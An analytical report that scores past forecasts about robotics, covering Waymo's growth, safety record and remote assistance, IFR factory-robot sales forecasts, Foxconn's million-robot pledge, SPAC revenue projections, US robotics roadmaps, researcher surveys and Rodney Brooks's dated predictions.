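Uber and Cruise both had serious technical faults, and in both cases management made the consequences worse. But the technology was workable, since Waymo was already providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week when General Motors gave up on Cruise. A forecast, based on Argo's closure, that driverless taxis were decades away would have proved wrong within about two years. Farley's statement has held up better because he specified "profitable" and "at scale", and Alphabet still does not publish separate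 accounts for Waymo.

### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

Demonstrations came long before the service. Brooks recalls a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's cars onto a freeway and back. Google had started the project in 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In February 2023, 14 years after the project began, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By June 2026, less than three and a half years later, the total had reached 271.3 million.

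Waymo's paid rides grew steeply for a while, but extrapolating from its best two years was as misleading as trusting executives' promises. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that at the same rate Waymo would probably reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 the figure was a little over 400,000, and by November it was more than half a million, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Waymo is very likely to miss its own target of a million a week by the end of 2026.

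Waymo's fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles in November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with a service in September. Most of the cars are in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only about 50 in Houston.

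Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. It takes the human rate from police reports, excludes freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this comparison, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death, which implies about three of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses legally required crash reports that researchers can check.

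Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or only about three in 271 million miles. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo has struggled on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. It also recalled its whole fleet to fix software that let cars enter closed lanes and failed to keep them stopped when police signalled by hand.

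### The people behind the driverless cars

In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and suggests what to do. The car's software can reject the suggestion. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, of Waymo's remote staff, only an emergency team in the United States can move a car, and only when it has stopped. Changing Lanes contrasts this with Baidu and WeRide in China, whose staff can drive the cars remotely.

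A self-driving car's ability to reject a remote worker's advice is an imperfect safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. All seven companies Markey questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

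Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, according to state filings cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Cruise's staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles in 2023, according to The New York Times, though that figure probably included kinds of help that Waymo's does not.

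Waymo's figure may understate the help too. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. At one stop every 200 miles, the 4 million miles the fleet drove each week in February would produce about 20,000 stops, or one for every 35 minutes of staff time. Some of the staff handle crashes, and Waymo needs spare people for busy periods, but the staff probably also answer many questions that do not appear as stops in the filings.

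In December 2025, a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent more requests for confirmation than Waymo could promptly handle. A backlog built up, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Brooks also describes workers whom Waymo pays about $20 through an app called Honk for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

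Waymo's service fulfills Brin's promise, but not the stricter promise of a car that needs no human help. One remote worker for 43 cars is close enough to driverless for a forecast about jobs or costs, provided the forecaster also counts the cleaners, mechanics and people who close car doors, but not for a forecast about what the car can do alone. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether such services make money, and the rate per mile did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo's California cars also need remote help when driving without a rider, which accounted for 47.9 percent of their miles.

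### Why Waymo survived

Waymo had patient owners. Google had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, before it had any paying passengers, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. This funding gave Waymo more time, but it does not explain why Waymo outlasted Cruise and Apple's project, which each had more than $10 billion.

Waymo also made the problem easier by running its cars only in areas it has mapped in detail. The maps show the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the software mainly has to track what moves. The 12 service areas whose sizes appear in Herger's list total about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04 percent of US land. Before opening in Munich, Waymo planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

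Waymo admits passengers in stages, first employees, then people on a waiting list, then anyone with the app. It opened its Houston service to the waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone on 20 August, about six months later. The same step took about six weeks in Tampa, as Waymo (2026) announced on 14 October. New cities seem to be getting easier to add, which is good evidence that the system is not simply memorising each one.

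Tesla sold customers a system meant to work on almost any road without detailed maps, and relied on the driver to correct it. Brooks wrote in July 2026 that Tesla's taxis still had a person inside or in a car following behind. Starting in a small area without a driver produced a public service at least five years sooner than Tesla's approach.

Like Waymo, Cruise operated in limited areas with detailed maps and remote staff, so those choices were not enough to ensure success. Cruise differed from Waymo in how fast it expanded during 2023 and how it treated regulators after a serious crash. Luck probably mattered too, because an equally bad crash in 2021 could have stopped Waymo. With only one clear American survivor, and Amazon's Zoox a distant second, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

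### How far driving resembles other robot work

A self-driving car has one task and only a few controls: steering, accelerator and brake. It has to avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to handle objects all day, using hands that may have 20 joints and adjusting its force for an egg or a saucepan. Waymo could also buy finished cars from Jaguar and add sensors, whereas the makers of general-purpose robots are still developing the hands.

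Roads have rules, markings and signs that most drivers follow, while kitchens have none. Even so, Waymo's cars were still failing to handle exceptions such as police hand signals and construction zones 17 years after the project began. A robot that does many jobs will face different exceptions in each. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and wait for help, but a two-legged robot that switches off will fall over, and one that stops while carrying boiling water is still a hazard.

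Other robots have an advantage over self-driving cars because their errors do less harm. A crash can kill, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up, so a car has to fail much less often, and showing that it does takes longer. If a machine has no failures in n attempts, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A maker can therefore show that a robot drops fewer than one towel in 100 with 300 perfect attempts, which might take a few days. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, and showing a lower rate would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo did not have that many driverless miles until years after it opened to the public.

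When a robot's failures have minor consequences, a company can sell it earlier and improve it in use, as Amazon does with arms that still fail on about one grasp in ten. This advantage disappears when the robot handles knives, works near a gas stove or lifts an elderly person out of bed. It is also smaller when someone has to stay nearby to fix the robot's mistakes, such as by picking up a towel it dropped.

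Repeating one job in a factory is easier than driving in most respects, so Waymo's 11 years from first project to public service would probably be too pessimistic a forecast for factory robots. General household work is harder than driving in most respects. Waymo could choose its streets, map them and keep its cars off the rest, but a company that sells household robots has to accept whatever homes its customers live in.

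## Forecasts of robot sales and revenue

Most promises about driverless cars gave a date, but forecasts of robot sales usually give a quantity as well, so they can be scored by how far off the number was. The longest series comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that publishes a yearly count of new industrial robots and a forecast for the next few years.

Most of these robots are factory arms that repeat one job. They are a useful benchmark because companies have bought them since the 1960s. If specialists often misjudge sales of a machine with such a long history, their forecasts for a new kind of robot deserve less trust.

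### Seven forecasts of factory robots

The table compares seven IFR forecasts with a later official count. The last column gives the error from assuming that sales would stay at the last full year's level.

| Edition | Target year | Forecast | Later count | Error | Error if assuming no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 | 191,800 | 304,000 | −37% | −48% |
| 2014 | 2017 | 281,000 | 400,000 | −30% | −55% |
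| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 391,000 | +6% | −35% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | 394,000 | +32% | −25% |
| 2018 | 2021 | 625,000 | 526,000 | +19% | −28% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% | −24% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 601,000 | +15% | −14% |

The counts for 2016 to 2020 come from the IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022), and those for 2021 and 2022 from its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (2023). The 2025 count is derived from the forecast in the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) of 655,000 installations in 2026, 9 percent more than in 2025. The 2014 forecast is derived from ASME's *Robots Grow in Numbers*, which reports that the IFR expected 200,000 robots in 2014 and 12 percent annual growth after that.

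The IFR's forecasts were off by 21 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for assuming no growth. However, they did worse than the no-growth assumption in 2017 and, narrowly, in 2022.

Whether a forecast was too low or too high depended largely on how sales were going when it was made. The IFR's *Executive Summary* (2013) came just after sales had slipped by 4 percent, and its forecast of 6 percent annual growth from 2014 to 2016 was far too low. The forecasts of 2017, 2018 and 2022 followed years in which sales had risen by 16, 30 and 31 percent, and all three were much too high. The two forecasts that came within 6 percent were made when the market was calmer. In 2016 Chinese growth had slowed and carmakers were cutting investment, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Growth in demand for industrial robots halves as China, carmakers cut back*, and in 2019 the IFR expected flat sales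 for the year.

### China, the trade dispute and the pandemic

China accounts for about half of the error in the 2013 forecast. The IFR expected 38,000 robots to be sold there in 2016, but its *How robots conquer industry worldwide* (2017) put the number at 87,000. Part of that gap comes from a change in what the IFR counted, so even a forecast that got demand right would have looked too low. The IFR's 2013 figures for China left out robots made by Chinese companies. By 2015 those companies supplied 20,400 of the 68,600 robots sold in China, according to the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016). If their share was similar in 2016, they made about 26,000 of the 87,000. South Korea's sales were also more than double the forecast, but some companies there began reporting only in 2015.

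The pandemic explains only part of the large error in 2020. Sales had already fallen by about 8 percent in 2019, when trade conflict between the United States and China led customers to postpone investments, the IFR told Drives & Controls. Before the pandemic, the IFR expected growth of about 12 percent a year from 2020, according to Müller's *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan*. At that rate, installations would have risen from 391,000 robots in 2019 to 438,000 in 2020. By this estimate, the pandemic accounts for about 44,000 of the 127,000 robots by which installations fell short of the forecast, and the earlier slowdown accounts for the other 83,000.

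The same forecast was much more accurate for all its years combined. In 2017 the IFR expected factories to install 1.68 million robots between 2017 and 2020, and they installed 1.61 million, an error of 4 percent. Factories installed more robots than expected in the first two years and fewer in the last two. The total would have been a good guide for a robot maker deciding how much factory space to build, but the figure for 2020 was much too high.

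The 2019 forecast was close partly by luck. It assumed that the world economy would be more stable in 2020. Instead, the pandemic kept sales flat that year, and a boom in 2021 made up most of the shortfall.

When the IFR made its 2022 forecast, order books were full and demand had never been higher (*WR report all-time high with half a million robots installed*, 2022). Sales then stalled at around 540,000 to 550,000 a year for three years. *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025) counts 542,076 installations in 2024, including 295,045 in China. In 2025, installations in China rose to 354,000, while those in the rest of the world stayed at about 247,000.

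China's yearly robot installations have roughly quadrupled since 2016, while those of all other countries combined have grown by about a fifth. Forecasting world robot sales now largely means forecasting how much Chinese factories will invest. The errors in the table therefore have mostly economic causes and are weak evidence of what robots can do.

The IFR now expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Its last five forecasts in the table were too high by 16 percent on average. If this one is too high by the same percentage, there will be about 700,000 installations, but five forecasts with overlapping periods are weak evidence for a correction.

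### Foxconn's million robots

In July 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones and other electronics, announced that Foxconn would go from 10,000 robots to 300,000 within a year and one million within three years. The robots would do simple work such as spraying, welding and assembly.

The IFR's figures gave immediate reason to doubt Foxconn's plan. The world had about 1.15 million industrial robots at the end of 2011, and 166,000 had been sold that year. Foxconn would have needed 330,000 a year, twice those worldwide sales. It planned to build its own model, the Foxbot, but it would have had to become by far the world's largest robot manufacturer almost immediately.

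In December 2013, seven months before the deadline, *Top Robotics-Related Stories of 2013* (Tobe, 2013) described Foxbots as "slowly entering" Foxconn's factories. By the autumn of 2016, more than two years after the deadline, Foxconn had about 40,000 robots in its Chinese factories, or 4 percent of its target of one million. By Müller's count, all the factories in China together did not have a million industrial robots until 2021, so the slip ratio would have been more than 3 even if Foxconn had owned every robot in the country.

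The number of robots may understate how much work Foxconn automated. Demaitre (2016), in *How Well Did Our 2016 Robots and Markets Predictions Do?*, mentions reports that robots had replaced as many as 60,000 of its workers. That would be a large change for one company, but Gou had promised a much larger one.

Assembly was probably the main technical obstacle. Factory robots had welded and painted for decades, but assembling a phone means handling small, often flexible parts. New phone models also arrive every year, so a factory has to spread the cost of programming a robot over a short production run.

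### Did the robotics industry double?

According to a 2017 market forecast, robotics, then supposedly a $24.5 billion industry, would double to about $49 billion by 2022.

In June 2022 the IFR's *Sustainable! How robots enable a green future* (2022) put the industry's yearly turnover at $50 billion, a quarter more than the $40 billion of 2016. Both figures cover complete robot systems, including software and the equipment around the robot, so the first figure's close match with the forecast does not show that the forecast was accurate.

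The IFR also publishes a narrower figure for the robots alone. It was $13.1 billion in 2016, according to Reuters' *Electronics industry drives 2016 industrial robot sales*, and $16.2 billion in 2017, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Industrial robot sales have doubled in five years* (2018). It then changed little, and the record reported in the IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* is $16.7 billion. By this measure, the industry did not come close to doubling in five years, or even in the eight years to 2024.

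The starting figure of $24.5 billion matches neither definition, so the forecaster must have been counting something else, perhaps including some robots used outside factories. Scoring the forecast fairly would require the same source's figure for 2022, compiled the same way.

The IFR estimates the broad figure by multiplying the value of the robots by about three, so it isn't an independent measurement either. The IFR gave roughly $50 billion for 2018 in *Robot investment reaches record 16.5 billion USD* and was still giving $50 billion in 2021 and 2022. A forecast checked against such a rounded number could look correct for several years in a row.

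Because robot prices have fallen, a forecast could have been right about unit sales and still wrong about revenue. Dividing the total value by the number of robots gives an average price of about $45,000 in 2016 and, if the $16.7 billion record refers to 2024, about $31,000 that year. On that assumption, factories bought over 80 percent more robots in 2024 than in 2016 but spent only 27 percent more on them, before adjusting for inflation.

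The market research company IDC used a much wider definition, which included related services. In January 2017 it forecast that spending on robotics would reach $188 billion in 2020. Three years later, just before the pandemic, it forecast $128.7 billion for 2020, including drones. The first forecast was 46 percent higher than the second. Even the lower number was more than twice the IFR's broad figure, so "the robotics market" could mean $17 billion, $50 billion or well over $100 billion in roughly the same period.

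### Newer kinds of robot are harder to count

Service robots work outside manufacturing, in places such as warehouses, hospitals, farms and restaurants. The IFR counted 16,067 sold for professional use in 2012, about a third of them unmanned aircraft, mostly for the military. By 2021 its definition excluded remotely controlled drones, so a long-range forecast made in 2012 would no longer refer to the same group of machines.

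Counts of the same year's sales can also differ when made only a year apart. The IFR's *World Robotics 2021* (2021) reported sales of 131,800 professional service robots in 2020. The next edition reported 121,000 for 2021, up 37 percent, which implies about 88,000 for 2020. Each total came from a sample of just over 200 companies, and the sample changed between editions. A forecast of 131,800 for 2020 would have matched the first edition's count but been 49 percent higher than the figure implied by the second. For factory robots, the same two editions differ by less than 3 percent.

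The IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report sales of almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Like Amazon's shelf carriers, these transport and logistics robots do little manipulation.

Collaborative robots, such as Baxter and Universal Robots' arms, are designed to work safely near people. They allow a more direct comparison because the IFR made forecasts for both them and factory robots as a whole. In a 2016 report, the IFR predicted that human-robot collaboration would "have a breakthrough" by 2019 and that compact collaborative robots would drive the market. The report's forecast of total installations in 2019 was within 6 percent of the actual number, but the IFR badly misjudged collaborative robots, the newest part of the market. In 2018 factories installed fewer than 14,000 of them, about 3 percent of all new industrial robots. In October 2021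 the IFR described human-robot collaboration as "still in its infancy".

Collaborative robots arguably had a "breakthrough", since their sales grew by 23 percent in 2018 and by half in 2021. But they made up only 3 percent of sales, so they were not driving the market.

### Berkshire Grey and Sarcos

Around 2021, several robotics companies went public by merging with listed shell companies that had raised money to buy a business. Companies that list in the usual way rarely publish revenue projections, because investors can sue over them. Lawyers generally believed that mergers carried less of this risk, so companies with few sales could show investors projections of rapid growth over five years. US regulators tightened the rules for these mergers in 2024.

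Berkshire Grey, a Massachusetts company, made robotic systems that pick and sort goods in warehouses. It had revenue of $35 million in 2020 and told investors in February 2021 to expect $59 million that year and more than $900 million in 2025. A merger valued the company at up to $2.7 billion.

Berkshire Grey's actual revenue was $50.9 million in 2021 and $65.9 million in 2022. The projection for the first year was 16 percent too high, which is an ordinary error by the IFR's standards. The later projections were less plausible. To reach $900 million in 2025, the company would have had to grow by nearly 140 percent a year after growing by 29 percent in 2022. SoftBank bought it in 2023 for about $375 million, so there will be no public 2025 figure to compare with the projection.

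Sarcos, based in Utah, was developing Guardian XO, a powered suit that would let a worker lift heavy loads repeatedly. When it announced its merger in April 2021, it planned to start selling the suit in 2022. Its revenue was $5.1 million in 2021, $14.6 million in 2022 and $6.1 million in 2023, but much of this came from development contracts and a company it had bought, not from sales of the suit. In November 2023 Sarcos gave up its main hardware projects to focus on software for other companies' robots, and it later renamed itself Palladyne AI.

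Berkshire Grey had a working product and customers, but it projected sales as though new customers would arrive much faster. Sarcos had no product in regular use on which to base a projection. Both companies promised growth that would mostly come several years after shareholders had to vote on their mergers.

### A trade editor reviews his own predictions

Trade analysts seldom return to their old forecasts, but Demaitre did so for The Robot Report in December 2016. In January he had made five predictions for the year:

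1. Industrial automation would continue to raise productivity.
2. Robots on land, at sea and in the air would become more autonomous.
3. People would find new uses for AI and robotics.
4. Robots would enter households, but not all of them would succeed.
5. There would be no robot apocalypse, and robots would help people around the world.

None of the five predictions contains a number, and all of them would probably have come true in any year. Demaitre admitted that the productivity prediction was "pretty safe". Most of the five would earn little credit under the scoring rules used for Rodney Brooks's dated predictions, even though they came true.

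The review is most useful on a separate list of 16 consumer robots to look out for in 2016, because the list named products and an expected year and so could be checked. Demaitre reported that most of the robots on the list or shown at that January's Consumer Electronics Show, including Jibo, were not yet available by December.

He was less critical about laundry. He wrote that folding robots were among those "proliferating", but the best-known one, Laundroid, never went on general sale.

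### Who made the forecasts, and why

The errors were generally smaller for established machines. The IFR's forecasts were off by an average of 21 percent, while Foxconn reached only 4 percent of a target and one projection required Berkshire Grey's revenue to grow nearly fourteenfold in three years. The size of the gap is uncertain because these cases involve different forecasters and periods. Collaborative robots are better evidence because the same organisation forecast the markets for collaborative and established robots in the same report.

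Past sales probably account for much of the difference. The IFR could start from hundreds of thousands of robots a year, bought by carmakers and electronics companies that would need replacements. Even a poor guess about growth was unlikely to change the total by much in three years. A forecaster with almost no past sales to start from has to guess whether customers will want the robot at all.

The IFR had some incentive to be optimistic, since ASME reports that its data come from projections by its members, the leading robot makers. Executives of KUKA and ABB, two of the largest, presented the 2017 forecast, which overshot the most of the seven. But a wish to promote robots cannot explain the forecasts of 2013 and 2014, which were far too low. Robot makers also use such forecasts to decide how many robots to build, and they lose money if they build too many.

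Gou and the newly listed companies had stronger reasons to exaggerate than the IFR did. Foxconn faced rising wages and intense criticism of its working conditions after a series of worker suicides in 2010, and Gou could present a million robots as an answer to both. Berkshire Grey and Sarcos needed shareholders to approve their mergers. Unlike the IFR, which has to publish a new count every autumn, none of them had to compare the original forecast with the result.

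## Researchers' dated predictions about robots

University researchers do not sell robots, so their forecasts ought to be more cautious than Foxconn's or Berkshire Grey's. American roboticists have published research plans with dated goals since 2009, and machine-learning researchers have answered surveys about when robots will be able to do particular tasks. Rodney Brooks published his own list of dated predictions in 2018.

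### The US robotics roadmaps

In the summer of 2008, more than 140 people from companies, national laboratories and universities attended workshops to plan American robotics research. *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009) reports that the organisers presented the resulting roadmap to members of Congress the following May, and that Brooks spoke there about manufacturing. The roadmap had horizons of 5, 10 and 15 years. *Robotics Roadmap for US Robotics* (Wright, 2020) describes the later editions.

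The researchers wanted research funding, although they had no robots to sell. In *Formulation of a U.S. National Strategy for Robotics*, Christensen (2012) says that explicitly linking research to economic growth was essential because it helped convince others that new funding would pay off. The effort worked, and the federal government launched a National Robotics Initiative in 2011.

The second edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics*, came out on 20 March 2013, so its 5-, 10- and 15-year deadlines fall in March of 2018, 2023 and 2028. Many of its goals are specific enough to check. The table gives scores for five that concern manipulation and personal help.

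| Goal | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hands with few independent joints grasp objects robustly | 2018 | Roughly met |
| Hands with ten or more independent joints grasp objects and do limited dexterous manipulation | 2023 | Partly met in 2018, in a laboratory |
| Robots help healthcare workers move patients safely in and out of hospital beds | 2018 | Missed, apart from prototypes and simple lifting aids |
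| Robots groom, wash and dress people with impairments | 2023 | Missed |
| A robot shows that it can learn a task as complex as preparing a meal in an ordinary home from demonstrations | 2023 | Partly met |

*A Roadmap to Progress Measurement Science in Robot Dexterity and Manipulation* (Falco, Marvel and Messina, 2014) reported that simple hands, typically with three fingers, were already reaching factories in early 2014. In 2018 Google's QT-Opt arms, which had only two fingers, grasped new objects reliably but did much worse when they had to empty a bin, so it is debatable whether they count as "robust".

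The roadmap gave no success rate for its robot hands, and roboticists had no standard test. Falco and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology objected that the usual definition of dexterous manipulation provided no way to measure it. They wanted a test similar to an existing one for artificial hands, which scores the wearer's success and speed on 26 tasks.

In 2018, about halfway to the deadline for more complex hands, OpenAI's five-fingered hand turned a block to requested positions. The researchers placed the block on the hand's palm, so it showed the manipulation that the goal required but not the grasping.

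The care goals fared worse. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had given a solid demonstration, by which he meant one that works repeatedly, of a robot that could get an elderly person in or out of bed, wash them or help them use the toilet. In 2015 the Japanese institute RIKEN had shown an experimental robot, Robear, that lifted people out of bed, and some Japanese care homes use simpler motorised lifting aids. A generous scorer could count these towards the 2018 goal. Without them, that goal's slip ratio was at least 2.7 by mid-2026, and the ratio for grooming and dressing was at least 1.3.

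Google and Toyota came closest to the meal-preparation goal. Google's SayCan robots carried out most of their instructions in a real office kitchen in 2022. In September 2023, six months after the deadline, the Toyota Research Institute reported that its robots had learned skills such as pouring liquids from demonstrations. These are parts of cooking, but neither group had shown a robot learning to make a meal in an ordinary home.

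The roadmap's introduction is more optimistic than its goals. It describes robots as already giving independence to people who once relied on family or nurses to shave, cook or use the toilet. A few people had gained some independence this way in trials. In 2011 Henry Evans, who is paralysed, shaved his own face by remotely controlling a PR2 robot. The roadmap still listed a robot that could groom someone without such control as a goal for 2023.

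### Were the researchers more cautious than the companies?

Rethink Robotics promised in 2012 that a factory could have Baxter working within an hour of unpacking it. The 2013 roadmap's targets for setting up a new assembly operation were under 24 hours by 2018 and one hour by 2028. Assembly is harder than the simple jobs Rethink had in mind, but the researchers clearly expected slower progress on factory work.

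Researchers were as optimistic about driving as the executives were. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* predicted that by March 2018 autonomous vehicles would be able to drive in any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads, about as safely as a person. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe happened that month, and even Waymo's cars still work only in areas the company has mapped. The slip ratio for driving in any city is therefore at least 2.7, compared with a median of at least 2.1 for the companies' promises.

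The researchers could reply that their goals were conditional. The 2013 edition describes its goals for service robots as possible "with sustained research and development", and funding may have fallen short. Brooks similarly says of care robots that he was far too optimistic in 2018 about how much basic research governments would fund. The 2024 edition (Computing Community Consortium, 2024) says that robotics no longer seems to be a national priority. It reports that the United States fell in 15 years from fourth to tenth place in the use of industrial robots.

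Lack of money may explain part of the delay in care robots, but not the delay in autonomous driving, on which several companies spent billions of dollars.

The first roadmap also missed an important success. Its section on planning and navigation concentrated on robots in highly unstructured places. By 2013 the biggest change had been the arrival of large commercial fleets, such as Kiva's warehouse robots, in more orderly places where navigation is easier. The second edition says that the first had not considered this.

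Progress in manipulation was slower. When the 2016 edition appeared, Christensen, who led the roadmaps, said the most advanced robots had the grasping abilities of a one-year-old, according to UC San Diego. The roadmap called for at least the dexterity of a young child.

### A survey of machine-learning researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016, 352 of them replied. Each estimated when AI would be able to do a few tasks from a list of 32. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not anyone tried it or built a product.

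Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The median date is when the combined chance reaches 50 percent.

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
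| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years (early 2022) | Late |
| Assemble any Lego set from the pieces and instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years (late 2024) | Late |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 years (early 2028) | Robots reached the necessary speed in April 2026 |

Only about 30 people answered for each task, and most of them were specialists in machine learning, not robotics.

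A follow-up paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They gave most of the survey's 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Installing the electrical wiring in a new house was one of the few exceptions. For tasks that were also in a 2022 survey, the expected dates were on average about a year earlier than in that survey.

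### Running, laundry and Lego in 2026

In April 2025, the fastest robot in Beijing's first half marathon for humanoids finished in 2 hours 40 minutes, or about 38 minutes per 5 km. A year later, a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran the half marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with a human record of about 57 minutes. The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than the human record of 12 minutes 49 seconds for a single 5 km road race. This was not the exact race in the survey, but keeping up that pace for 21 km is harder than for 5 km. The slip ratio is about 0.8, so the researchers were slightly too pessimistic.

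The laundry forecast was too optimistic. In 2025 Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* still judged people better than machines at folding, because fabric crumples and creases unpredictably. In early 2026 Weave Robotics, a California start-up, began delivering a folding robot, Isaac 0, to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Jungco's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (2026), the robot costs about $8,000, takes 30 to 90 minutes, presumably for a full load, and gets help from remote staff when stuck. At an assumed 20 seconds per garment, a shop employee would fold 40 garments in about 13 minutes.

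Weave showed a newer model, Isaac 1, folding laundry at a promotional event in June. According to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*, the robot has a motorised base so it can also move around the home and tidy up.

The survey asked what the best laboratories could do, and a product on sale may fall short of that. If none of those laboratories could match a shop employee when Isaac 0 went on sale, the slip ratio for laundry was already at least 1.7.

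The predicted date for Lego also passed without a robot that could do the task. Laboratory robots had joined ordinary bricks into simple shapes, but being able to build any set is much harder, because sets also contain tiny, flexible and oddly shaped parts. A robot would have to find each part in a pile, turn it the right way round and press it into place without breaking what it had already built.

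One early result and two late ones are not evidence of bias. A median forecast gives each task a 50 percent chance of being achieved by its date. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the tasks independent, the chance of achieving exactly one of the three on time would be three in eight. Brier scores cannot reveal bias in these forecasts, because a 50 percent forecast gets the same score whether or not the task is achieved on time.

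The researchers expected robots to fold laundry about six years before they could outrun people, but running came first. Robots' running improved with stronger motors and training in simulation, which works better for feet on hard ground than for fingers on cloth. A race also has a clear course and doesn't require a robot to judge what to pick up.

### Brooks's list of 2018

Brooks gave most of his predictions a "no earlier than" date and a few a "by" date. He marked some events as "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. The table shows how Brooks judged his predictions about robots in mid-2026.

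| Prediction | Date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot gets around almost any US home | Laboratory: no earlier than 2026; expensive product: 2030; affordable product: 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet; products open |
| Dexterous hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Marked correct early |
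| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory: no earlier than 2025; in use: 2028 | No plausible demonstration; date for use marked correct early |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people | Not before 2050 | Open |

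None of the robot predictions has failed so far, but this is only weak evidence of their accuracy. The 2013 roadmap predicted that robots would perform general care tasks with only high-level supervision by March 2028, while Brooks predicted that robots able to help elderly people in several ways would arrive no earlier than 2028. If neither kind of robot exists by the end of 2028, the roadmap will have been wrong and Brooks will have been right.

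Brooks himself treats his dates as rough estimates of when robots will arrive, as well as lower limits. He describes his 2030 and 2035 dates for household robots as "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one in a laboratory. That worry makes sense only if the dates are also estimates, since a lack of progress makes a "no earlier than" prediction safer. As estimates, they look too early, and Brooks concedes that he was a little too optimistic overall.

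His "by" dates are a stricter test, because a delay can prove them wrong. Only one robot entry has such a date, 2040. Elsewhere on the list, he predicted tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and he now accepts that this will not happen. He also thinks his 2031 date for a major city to ban human drivers from a large area is in "grave danger". Many readers considered him a pessimist in 2018, but he was too optimistic in these two predictions.

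Among Brooks's predictions that may have been too pessimistic, the most doubtful is about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Brooks still considers his prediction accurate because Waymo's cars depend on remote staff and so are not what companies had promised, but his 2018 wording does not mention remote help. By that wording he was too pessimistic by more than seven years, unless "arbitrary" excludes a service that sometimes asks passengers to walk to the car. He does count services like Waymo's when judging another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, but the looser definition does not change his verdict on that one.

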